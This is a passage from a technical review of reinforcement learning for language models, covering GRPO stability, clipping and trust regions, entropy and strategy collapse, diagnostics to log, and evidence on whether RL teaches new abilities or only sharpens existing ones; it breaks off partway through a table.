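In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) give a good reason not to choose the most accurate of several supervised checkpoints for reinforcement learning. They studied *distillation*, in which a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. The student learned Countdown-3, a puzzle in which the player combines three given numbers to make a target number. They then trained each checkpoint on the four-number version for 300 steps of reinforcement learning, with three random seeds per distillation recipe.

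The recipes differed in whether the teacher or the student wrote the practice responses, which direction of KL divergence the training loss used, and whether the learning rate was low or high. Students that practised on their own responses were better at the harder puzzles at first. Some checkpoints improved quickly under reinforcement learning, but then their rewards collapsed. The checkpoints that ended highest had learned from the teacher's responses and began near 0% accuracy on the four-number puzzle.

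A model with accuracy near 0% can still have enough to learn from. At a success rate of 1%, a batch with dozens of prompts will usually contain several informative groups. How the checkpoint changes after those first successes matters more than whether it starts at 1% or 10%.

It isn't clear why the slow starters did better, though more varied responses may be part of the reason. Distillation with the forward KL divergence, which penalises a student for missing responses that the teacher gives, produced larger gains from repeated sampling on the original puzzle. One of the two best recipes used forward KL, but the other used reverse KL with a high learning rate, so variety can't be the full explanation. The evidence is also limited to small students and puzzles that needed only short reasoning.

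Pass@k on the target task is probably a better guide for choosing a checkpoint than single-attempt accuracy, because it shows how many prompts can produce a first success. A short trial of reinforcement learning is also useful, but here it would have favoured the checkpoints that improved fastest at first, so the trial has to run long enough to reveal a later collapse.

### Separating the anchor from the advantage estimator

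A literature search found no experiment from 2026 that starts a language model near zero success and varies the anchor and the advantage estimator separately. The star graphs would suit such an experiment. A trainer could test each of two or three values of β with a group baseline and with a critic, starting from success rates of zero, 0.1% and 20%. The arithmetic predicts that every combination will fail at zero, but it doesn't show how much the choice matters at 0.1%.

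In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) describe their GRPO runs as "cold-start", meaning without a supervised stage. They kept β at zero and varied the batch size, the group size and the *adapter*, a small set of added parameters that they trained instead of the full model. The best Qwen3-8B run reached 84% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B never passed 4%. They suggest that the amount of pretraining explains the gap, but a low starting success rate could produce the same pattern.

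*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* compares a critic-based estimator with group normalisation on a 30-billion-parameter base model, and the results favour group normalisation. But both runs kept a KL penalty, so they differ only in the estimator.

Kaddour's work on small transformers is the closest match. In one experiment, the sequences were seven to ten binary tokens long, so a random policy succeeded between 0.78% and 0.1% of the time, the lower figure being almost exactly the rate in the running example. Kaddour ran GRPO in groups of eight, with and without a KL penalty. Kaddour's own method, TPO, uses the same normalised rewards but updates the policy differently. The table shows the final error rates.

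| Sequence length | Starting success rate | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without it | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.78% | 14.5% | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 0.39% | 27.6% | 92.5% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 0.20% | 30.0% | Over 95% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 50.4% | Over 95% | 7.4% |

Removing the penalty was disastrous, but this penalty measured drift from the sampling policy, not from a fixed reference. It kept the policy steady while Kaddour took several steps on each batch. The result is therefore not evidence against dropping a fixed-reference penalty, but it does suggest that a run with few successes needs something to limit the size of its steps.

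In a related test with groups of 32, removing silent groups from the loss, as is usually advised, raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7%. Silent groups contribute nothing on the first step, but once the informative groups have moved the policy, the KL penalty on the silent groups pulls it back towards the sampling policy. Training with only one step per batch would not provide this benefit.

TPO's results show that the form of the update can matter a lot once successes appear. TPO multiplies each response's sampling probability by the exponential of its normalised reward, rescales the products to sum to one over the group, and trains the policy towards that target. With one success among 16 equally likely responses, the target gives the success 81% of the group's probability. At the same learning rate, the first step is about three times as large as GRPO's, and the steps shrink as the policy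 approaches the target.

Kaddour also compared the two methods on language models, with 16 attempts per prompt. On a graph-colouring task, Qwen3-1.7B's score stayed near zero for 300 steps under GRPO but reached about 0.96 under TPO. Like GRPO, TPO learns nothing new from a group whose attempts all earn the same reward, so some groups must have contained attempts with different rewards. A flat GRPO run therefore doesn't prove that the model never succeeds, and the logs are worth checking for isolated successes before anyone collects demonstrations.

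## Keeping training stable as the policy moves away

After the first successes, the policy still needs many updates to make them common, and a few bad updates can undo the progress. Clipping and similar methods limit how far each round of updates can move the policy from the sampling policy. Each new batch comes from a newer sampling policy, so the limit moves with the policy and doesn't cap its total distance from the starting point.

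### How small steps add up

In the running example, going from a 0.1% to a 90% success rate raises the log-odds of success by 9.1. Suppose training does this in 100 equal steps. If the current success rate is p, a small step of size s in the log-odds has a KL divergence of about

$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,s^2$$

With s = 0.091, the largest KL divergence between successive policies, near p = 0.5, is only 0.001 nats. The divergences for all 100 steps add up to 0.041 nats, yet the final policy is 5.9 nats from the starting model. With 1,000 smaller steps, the sum falls to 0.004 nats and the final distance is still 5.9 nats. KL divergences between successive policies don't add up to the divergence between the first and the last, so a tight limit on each step still allows a very large total change.

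A step limit is useful because the advantages describe responses from the sampling policy. As the current policy moves away from the sampling policy, those responses become less representative of what it would generate. Researchers call the region where the responses are still representative enough a *trust region*.

### What a ratio limit does to a rare token

PPO and GRPO approximate a trust region with the ratio ρ, a token's current probability divided by its probability under the sampling policy. Differentiating the clipped objective gives the token's contribution to the update:

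$$g_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } \rho_t>1+\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } \rho_t<1-\varepsilon\\ \rho_t\,A\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where A is the response's advantage. Clipping only blocks pushes that would take a token further from its old probability. If other updates have made a token in a successful response less likely, the objective still pushes it back up.

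The table shows where the push stops for three tokens. The last column uses an illustrative limit of 10 percentage points on the change in probability itself.

| Probability under the sampling policy | Ceiling in a success, ε = 0.2 | Ceiling in a success, ε = 0.28 | Floor in a failure, ε = 0.2 | Range with an absolute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.128% | 0.08% | 0% to 10.1% |
| 50% | 60% | 64% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
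| 99% | None | None | 79.2% | 89% to 100% |

With the usual ε of 0.2, the rare token can gain only 0.02 percentage points, while the common one can lose almost 20. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to what the ratio estimates. A standard measure of the distance between two distributions is the *total variation*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It can also be written as an average over tokens from the sampling policy μ:

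$$D_{\text{TV}}(\mu,\pi)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\mu}\big[\,|\rho_t-1|\,\big]$$

Clipping uses one term of this average to limit how far the whole distribution moves. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 1%, its ratio is 100 and the one-token estimate of the total variation is 49.5, although total variation can never exceed 1 and the token has gained less than one percentage point. If a token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, its ratio is 0.81, which is still inside the clipping range.

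A token that starts at 0.1% probability takes 35 rounds to reach 50% if each round goes exactly to the ratio limit, and five with the absolute limit. This overstates how much clipping slows learning in the running example, because early on most groups contain no success and so don't raise the token's probability. Clipping starts to slow learning once successes are frequent enough for several updates on the same batch to raise the same token's probability.

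### Asymmetric clipping and direct limits

DAPO raised only the upper limit, setting ε to 0.28 for increases and 0.2 for decreases. This lifts the rare token's ceiling from 0.12% to 0.128%, which doesn't help much.

Qi and colleagues tested more drastic changes on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using these asymmetric limits as the baseline. Removing both limits for tokens with a sampling probability below 10% made learning substantially faster. When they removed only the upper limit, entropy stayed high but learning hardly sped up. When they removed only the lower limit, the model learned quickly at first, but then its entropy collapsed and the reward dropped. The usual argument for asymmetric clipping, that rare tokens need more room to rise, is therefore incomplete at best.

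According to *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)*, a documentation page for the training library verl, GRPO most often clips tokens that are numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus".

DPPO is the method that Qi and colleagues propose instead. It drops a token from the update when two conditions hold:

$$A\,(\rho_t-1)>0\quad\text{and}\quad D_t>\delta$$

The first condition is that the update would move the token's probability further from its old value. In the second, D_t estimates how far the whole next-token distribution has moved, and δ is the limit. The simplest estimate is the change in the sampled token's own probability, |π − μ|. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes this as limiting the absolute shift, whereas PPO limits the relative shift. A more detailed estimate that tracks the 20 most probable tokens did no better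 in tests.

Across five large training set-ups, four of them based on 30-billion-parameter models, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with asymmetric clipping and stayed stable, while the baselines often did not. It also raised the score of a learned reward model faster. Faster optimisation also starts to exploit the reward model's errors sooner, but the resulting model did well on AlpacaEval 2.0.

DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to decide whether an update moves the policy outwards. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) separates this direction test from the distance test, which is the only one DPPO replaces. With rare behaviour, there is also a risk that a limit loose enough to let a useful token rise from 0.1% to 10% in one round will let a token that was rewarded by luck rise as much.

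### When clipping never acts

Clipping has no effect if the trainer makes only one update per batch, as in DeepSeekMath. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown number puzzles with groups of eight.

GRPO was stable with two updates per batch. Removing the factor ρ from the update made almost no difference, but removing clipping made training unstable within 300 steps. With one update per batch, the reward rose and then collapsed during an 800-step run, while the policy moved far from the reference model. When a penalty on this drift was added, with β at 0.001, the reward still collapsed, reaching zero around step 900.

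Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a weak KL penalty limits the policy's average drift but not the few updates that destabilise training. They tried no other coefficient in this setting, and a stronger penalty did stabilise a related method that had no clipping. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a very weak penalty for stability, but we can infer little from it about stronger ones.

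When Kaddour trained small transformers using GRPO without a penalty on drift from the sampling policy, their error rose instead of falling. The runs with the penalty used a β of 0.04, forty times the Countdown value, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show which distribution it is better to stay close to. GRPO can also be erratic when it reuses data. With groups of 32 and the penalty in place, its final error was 4.3% with one pass over each batch, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen. TPO's error stayed below 2.3% throughout. TPO's gradient shrank to nearly zero once the policy had converged, whereas GRPO's stayed large even after its error had stopped improving.

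One pass was fine in these runs but led to collapse on Countdown. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for larger models. With Qwen3-14B, GRPO averaged 57.4% on five mathematics benchmarks with one update per batch and 51.1% with eight. With Qwen2.5-32B, the gap was only about one point. Pu and colleagues also got much better results with one update than with two. One update per batch is a reasonable default, but clipping then offers no protection, and the Countdown collapse came late enough that a short trial would have missed it.

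### Punishing tokens the model is sure of

Two groups traced collapse to much the same kind of update. Qi and colleagues used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% on them. Starting from a version with no limits on updates, they blocked only those in failed responses where a token's probability had fallen by at least 50 percentage points. Blocking these updates, which made up no more than 0.5% of the total, prevented the collapse, but blocking only those with falls of at least 80 points did not.

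Zhang and colleagues came at it from the other side, by asking which responses are most sensitive. If an outcome has probability p, changing it by a small amount d costs at least about

$$\text{KL}\approx\frac{d^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The same small change in probability adds about 25 times as much KL divergence at p = 99% as at p = 50%. LGPO therefore ignores any response whose average log-probability per token is above −0.15, or a typical token probability of about 86%. This kept Countdown training stable with one update per batch. Ignoring the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Ignoring only the confident responses with a positive advantage also led to collapse within 100 steps, so the confident failures had to be ignored too.

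The likely reason is that a failed response contains many correct tokens, such as those for grammar and routine arithmetic, and GRPO gives every token in the response the same negative advantage. This is a particular worry when successes are rare. In a group of 16 with one success, GRPO pushes down the probability of all the tokens in the other 15 responses.

However, LGPO can discard successes that depend on rare behaviour. Suppose a success depends on one token with a probability of 0.1% in a 1,000-token response. That token lowers the average log-probability by only 0.007. If the rest of the response is routine, the average can easily be above −0.15, and LGPO then discards the success. Exempting successes from the rule would keep them in the update but could make training less stable, because the formula above applies to successes and failures alike.

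### Stale samples and mismatched software

A single update per batch doesn't guarantee that the samples come from the current policy. Most large systems generate text with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, lists these causes of mismatch between the sampling policy and the current one: differences between programs, routing in mixture-of-experts models (which send each token through only some of their parameters), and delays in distributed training. Delays matter especially for agents, because a task with many tool calls may take so long that the trainer updates the policy several times before the attempt ends.

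Small differences between the two programs' log-probabilities add up over a long response. Suppose the difference at each token is an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 100 tokens, the typical error in the log-probability of the whole response is 0.1, or about 10% in the probability. An agent that takes 20 turns of 500 tokens each writes 10,000 tokens, so the typical error grows to 1.0, or a factor of 2.7 in the probability. If the errors all have the same sign, the total is about 100 instead of 1.

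The theoretical guarantees weaken even faster. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound that Qi and colleagues derive lets the true improvement fall short of the estimate by up to

$$2\,T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

where T is the maximum response length and D_max is the largest total variation at any token. With D_max at 0.001, this is 0.02 for 100 tokens but 2.0 for 1,000, which guarantees nothing. Li and colleagues make the same point about classical bounds in general. A worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic, but it shows why a per-token limit that works for short answers may not be enough for an agent.

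Lambert considers drift from the sampler, the program that generates the policy's training samples, to be the main failure in long agent tasks, rather than drift from the starting model. A policy can be very close to the starting model and still differ from the sampler.

Stability also depends on which probabilities the trainer treats as the sampling policy's. Many open-source systems recompute them with the training program before updating. In tests by Qi and colleagues, limiting drift from these recomputed probabilities let the mismatch grow until training collapsed. This change alone made an otherwise stable DPPO run unstable. Using the probabilities recorded during generation keeps the limit tied to the policy that produced the data, and skipping the recomputation cuts training compute by about 25%.

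### Screening whole trajectories

DPPO removes individual tokens from the update, but a removed token is still part of the context for every later token. If the policy would no longer write that token, the rest of the response follows from a context the policy would rarely reach. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps or drops the whole *trajectory*, the complete attempt with all its turns.

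Their measure uses p, the recorded probability of each sampled token, and q, its current probability. They average the KL divergence between "this token" and "any other token" over the attempt:

$$\bar D=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[p_t\ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}+(1-p_t)\ln\frac{1-p_t}{1-q_t}\right]$$

The trainer drops the attempt if this exceeds a threshold. The method has no critic or reference model. It samples one response per prompt and uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline.

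In the most direct test, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while screening either whole attempts or single tokens, using the same measure and threshold. Training stayed stable through 2,160 steps when they screened whole attempts. Screening tokens worked at first, but training collapsed by step 1,237, with the training reward falling from 0.18 to 0.01 and entropy rising from 0.37 to 5.6.

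The benefit over no screening appeared slowly. With samples about four updates old, another 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 33.7% on AIME problems after nearly 5,900 updates with screening and 30.6% without it. On a 30-billion-parameter model with samples eight updates old, versions with and without screening were still close at step 1,000, averaging between 64.0% and 66.5%. Screening seems most valuable in long runs, and it can work while rejecting very few attempts. One threshold that kept training stable rejected only 0.13% of them.

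Hu and colleagues also report failures that reward alone would not reveal. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stopped calling its tool within about 200 steps of GRPO training, while the same model trained with FlashREINFORCE still made more than three calls per attempt at step 600. In another test, they continued training from one checkpoint with two ways of averaging the loss. When every token in the batch counted equally, responses grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens in about 150 updates, and the share of responses cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3%, while reward fell only from 0.43 to 0.40. Averaging within each response first avoided this.

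Pu and colleagues found the opposite on AppWorld, where averaging within each response lowered the score. The baseline may explain the difference. Suppose half the responses in a batch succeed in 1,000 tokens each and the other half fail in 3,000. With a batch-wide baseline and equally weighted tokens, the failures get three times the total weight of the successes. A group baseline compares responses to the same prompt, which often have similar lengths, so the imbalance is smaller.

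The single-response design is risky when the target behaviour is rare. With a success probability of p = 0.001, a batch of 128 attempts has only a 12% chance of containing a success. If the screen drops that success, getting another takes 1,000 more attempts on average. The screen does not use rewards, so it is worth logging how many of the rejected attempts were successes.

### Entropy collapse and rare tokens

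A run can also fail gradually, as the policy stops trying alternatives. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the obvious remedy, a bonus for high entropy, made results much worse. With one update per batch, GRPO's average on Qwen2.5-32B was 48.6% without the bonus and 23.3% with it.

Their explanation is that entropy doesn't distinguish useful variety from noise. Words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however" often open a new line of reasoning. Under GRPO, the model gradually stopped using them where they were unlikely and produced them mainly when it was already confident. The bonus didn't restore them, and it made irrelevant words, such as "cost" in the middle of a derivation, more common.

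Lp-Reg protects unlikely tokens selectively. At each position, it builds a filtered copy of the policy's distribution by removing tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability and rescaling the rest to sum to one. It then penalises the KL divergence between the filtered distribution and the policy, averaged over the filtered distribution, so the penalty rises steeply as the policy's probability for a plausible token approaches zero. The penalty applies only where the sampled token is among the least likely 0.5% to 1% in the batch, has survived the filter and belongs to a response with a negative advantage.

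Lp-Reg averaged 60.2% on Qwen3-14B, compared with 57.5% for the next best method. These are the best scores during each run, which makes every method look better, including unstable ones. On Qwen2.5-32B, training continued for 3,000 steps without collapse. Removing the filter caused entropy to explode and performance to collapse, so the method depends on distinguishing plausible from implausible tokens.

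That filter is a problem for very rare behaviour. If the decisive token has a probability of 0.1% and the usual one has 99%, the cut-off is about 2%, so the decisive token counts as noise. Lp-Reg can preserve tokens whose probability is already above the cut-off, but it doesn't protect one as rare as the running example. To learn such behaviour, the trainer first has to raise the success rate by other means.

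### Strategy collapse

Entropy can also miss a loss of variety in solution methods, because a policy may vary its wording while always solving a problem the same way. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) defines a *strategy* as a set of responses that training tends to push up or down together. On MATH-500, this link was much stronger between responses that used the same recognisable solution method than between responses that used different ones.

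They observed sudden late drops in accuracy with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO (a variant that clips whole responses), and also when they added a KL penalty or a related one to GRPO. Their theory is that training concentrates the policy on one strategy, while solving varied problems requires several, so accuracy eventually gives way. They also propose a warning signal:

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G}v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\|v_i\|^2}$$

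Here v_i is the direction of change in the model's output scores that would make response i more likely. The index is 1 if the responses in a group are unrelated and equals the group size G if they are all the same. The index crossed the alarm level of 1.013 before accuracy fell, but in the GRPO example it did so early in training, so a crossing can signal that accuracy may fall but not when.

The theory also includes a proof that a fixed KL penalty can't always prevent the concentration. This seems to conflict with the exact solution to the anchored objective. For example, two methods might succeed 90% and 80% of the time, with β at 0.01. The exact solution reweights individual responses, so both methods remain in use and their successful responses keep their original proportions. The proof instead treats each method as a block with a single average reward, so the difference of 0.1 favours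 the better method by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Real networks probably fall somewhere between the two, because they can't adjust every response separately.

To prevent the collapse, the researchers had a stronger model suggest four solution methods per problem, trained the policy on all of them and penalised any method that grew faster than the others. Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% on AIME 2026, against 43.3% for the best baseline. The gap is only four problems out of 30, but this training approach also led in all the other main comparisons. The suggestions alone brought little or no gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the methods in balance.

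### What to log during a run

Comparing the signals is usually more informative than looking at any one alone. Silent groups in which every response fails should be counted separately from those in which every response succeeds, because the remedies are opposite. Drift from the sampler is easiest to interpret just before the first update on a fresh batch, when the parameters are identical and any difference comes from the software.

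| What to log | What failure looks like | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Flat at zero | Check the logs for isolated successes, then use easier instances, partial solutions or demonstrations |
| | Sudden fall after a steady rise | Return to an earlier checkpoint and check drift from the sampler before changing β |
| Share of silent groups | Nearly all groups fail | Raise the success rate first; tuning the anchor won't help |
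| | Nearly all groups succeed | Add harder prompts or stop |
| Entropy | Falls towards zero while held-out scores stall | Fewer updates per batch, a light anchor, or protection for plausible rare tokens |
| | Climbs steeply as the reward falls | Remove any entropy bonus and check for stale samples |
| KL to the reference | Sudden jump | Look for a bug, a gradient spike from the k3 estimator or a broken checkpoint |
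| | Returns towards zero and progress stops | Replace the reference or set β to zero |
| KL to the sampler | Above zero on fresh samples | Fix the mismatch between generation and training software |
| | Grows during the run | Use fresher samples, and limit drift from the recorded probabilities with DPPO or whole-trajectory screening |
| Response length and share cut off | Both rise while the reward stays flat | Check how the loss weights long failures, and how the reward treats cut-off responses |
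| Tool calls per attempt, for agents | Fall to zero | Return to an earlier checkpoint and check whether failed attempts are penalising tool use |

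## Judging what the trained model has learned and lost

A run can stay stable and end with a high reward even though the model has learned little new behaviour. Training may only have made the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find, and the model may have lost some others. To find out, a trainer has to compare the trained model with the starting model on the same prompts.

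### New behaviour and more frequent behaviour

Whether a behaviour counts as new depends on how many attempts one is willing to make. A useful measure is the number of attempts the starting model needs to match a single attempt by the trained model. If training raises the success rate on a prompt from p0 to p, that number is

$$k=\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-p_0)}$$

In the running example, with p = 0.9, the starting model needs about 2,300 samples. Anyone with a checker and enough compute could get the same result from that model, so training has made an existing behaviour much more frequent. A behaviour that starts at one in ten billion would need 23 billion samples, and it makes sense to call that behaviour new.

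For a set of problems, the usual comparison is between pass@k curves. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and training changes their success rates like this:

| Problems | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 80% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 5 | One in a million | 5% |
| 15 | One in a million | One in a million |

After training, pass@1 rises from 12.8% to 34.3%, while pass@256 falls from 79.8% to 65.5%. The pass@k curves before and after training cross at about 47 attempts. These curves show only the net loss, which combines 20 problems that training made practically unsolvable for the model with five that it made solvable.

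### The evidence that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on verifiable rewards and found this kind of crossing in almost every case. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and other models on programming and on mathematics with images.

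The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved all 19 problems that its trained version solved, plus four more.

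In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, with no KL penalty, and held back 821 similar problems:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
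| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The choice of algorithm made little difference to pass@256 on the training problems, which ended between 65.5% and 67.7% for six methods, including PPO with its critic. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 a lot, although in the ideal case a small penalty favours variety. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy closed only part of the gap between the two models.

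By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions was well ahead of its base model across the whole curve. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time stayed within the base model's abilities, while learning from a teacher could extend those abilities. Their reinforcement learning curves are strong evidence of a net loss, but a falling curve can hide new successes, as in the 100-problem example.

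### ProRL and the newer replies

*ProRL* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. It trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as *Scaling Up RL*, also using GRPO and periodically replacing the reference model. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), *ProRL*'s evidence came from two-dimensional puzzles made of letters, on which the starting model did badly.

Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's released models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version succeeded 96% of the time in one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved every problem within 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, including one-dimensional pattern puzzles, ProRL's model still outperformed the starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL's claim therefore holds on some tasks but not on others with similarly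 impressive gains at one attempt.

They also matched results problem by problem. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a KL penalty and sampled 256 attempts at each of 976 held-out problems.

| Model | Problems gained, out of those the starting model missed | Problems lost, out of those it solved |
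|---|---|---|
| ProRL, second version | 48 of 841 (5.7%) | 175 of 2,563 (6.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38 of 265 (14.3%) | 152 of 711 (21.4%) |

Losses outnumber gains by almost four to one in both rows. Much of this is because the starting models already solved most of the problems, so far more could be lost than gained. As shares of the problems that could be lost or gained, the losses and gains are much closer, particularly for ProRL.

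Some of these changes are sampling noise. A model whose success rate hasn't changed at all may fail 256 times in one test and succeed once in the next. If a problem has c successes across two such tests, the chance that all of them fall in the second test is

$$\binom{256}{c}\Big/\binom{512}{c}$$

This is 50% for one success and 3% for five. Only three of the 38 gains had five or more successes, and a few such cases could arise by chance among hundreds of problems. Of the 152 losses, 32 were on problems that the base model had solved at least five times. Noise alone would produce gains and losses equally often, so the losses are clearly real. The evidence for lasting gains is thin.

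Early in training, after two passes through the training problems, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems the base model had missed, but it later failed many of them again. On two of the harder benchmarks, continuing from the fifth pass to the twentieth raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Stopping when held-out pass@1 levelled off would have preserved most of the benefit.

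Chen and colleagues also restricted training to problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a reward scheme that makes failed answers less likely even when there are no successes. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on harder benchmarks. But if the model has a 99% chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, a group of eight attempts will still all fail 87% of the time. The result therefore shows that training can widen coverage when it stops reinforcing easy problems, but it provides little evidence about problems the model never solves. When Prakash and Buvanesh penalised failures on puzzles with no successes at all, the model's text degenerated.

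### What each test can establish

With a large k, a model can get a correct answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. They checked the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. Their AIME check covered only a handful of problems. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in their programming results, where the curves also crossed, because guesswork would almost never pass a full set of unit tests.

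The checker's scores can also reflect format rather than ability. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Short training runs appear to partly teach the model where to put the answer.

*Contamination*, the presence of test problems in a model's pretraining data, causes a different error. A base model that has memorised a solution can seem able to work it out, and training may only make the memorised solution easier to retrieve. Testing on new problems reduces this risk, but only testing on an unfamiliar kind of task comes close to removing it.

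Every result depends on k, the number of samples per problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training, when it always chose the most likely token, but solved after training. With 64 samples per problem, the starting model solved all 29.

#### Tasks the starting model almost never solves

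Sun and colleagues designed a test that avoids most of these problems. They turned *Manufactoria*, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots, into programming tasks with a newly invented syntax that no model could have seen in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures imply an average success rate below about 0.023%.

Plain GRPO stalled, as expected, because a group whose attempts all earn the same reward gives no learning signal. The team then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed, and later switched to a reward for passing all of them. The share of programs that passed every test stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed to nearly 100%. Matching that success rate with the starting model would take at least 20,000 attempts per problem.

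This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a practically new skill without demonstrations. It also shows why reward design matters, since partial credit supplied a signal where rewarding only complete solutions couldn't. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast with Qwen3-1.7B. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model never learned a behaviour that had a starting probability of about 0.5%, but the probability rose to nearly 50% when the reward gave credit for progress.

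A teacher can also help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near the limit of the model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Because the teacher supplied new information, the gains don't show what reinforcement learning could achieve alone.

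Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that the answer to the dispute depends on the starting model. The proposed test measures whether the model ever produces a full solution within a feasible budget and whether it can carry out each component skill separately. If the model already produces full solutions, training should amplify them. If it has the components but never combines them, the obstacle is composition. If a component is missing, the model must first acquire it. This account fits the disagreement well, because most of the problems on which base models catch up are ones they could already solve occasionally, while the *Manufactoria* tasks required a combination they almost never produced.

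Studies of the models' internals have had mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the distribution of final outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end. The studies measure different things, so both could be right, but neither establishes which problems a model can solve that it couldn't before training.

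### How finite groups erase rare solutions

Part of the loss of coverage comes from the way GRPO samples. Suppose a prompt has a common method and a rare one, which the policy currently uses successfully 45% and 5% of the time. A group can contain successes and failures but no example of the rare method. With p as the total success rate, q as the rate of the rare method and G as the group size, the probability of this is

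$$(1-q)^G-(p-q)^G-(1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance of missing the rare method. The other two subtract the chance of drawing a group that gives no learning signal, because every attempt succeeds by the common method or every attempt fails. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *F-GRPO*.

Such a group can make the rare method less likely even though it contains no evidence against it. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each of the three outcomes, and half the group succeeds by the common method while the other half fails. With a learning rate of 1, GRPO raises the common method's score by 0.5 and lowers the score for failure by 0.5. The success rate rises from 50% to 72%, but the rare method becomes less likely. After renormalising, the probabilities are 67.7% for the common method, 27.7% for failure and 4.6% for the rare method.

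Medium-sized groups do the most harm. Small groups often give no learning signal, so they cause fewer updates of this kind, and large groups usually include the rare method. The table shows the example alongside the results of training Qwen2.5-7B, whose base version scored 10.9% at pass@1 and 70.5% at pass@256 on the same mathematics tests.

| Group size | Groups that update without the rare method (example) | Trained model, pass@1 | Trained model, pass@256 |
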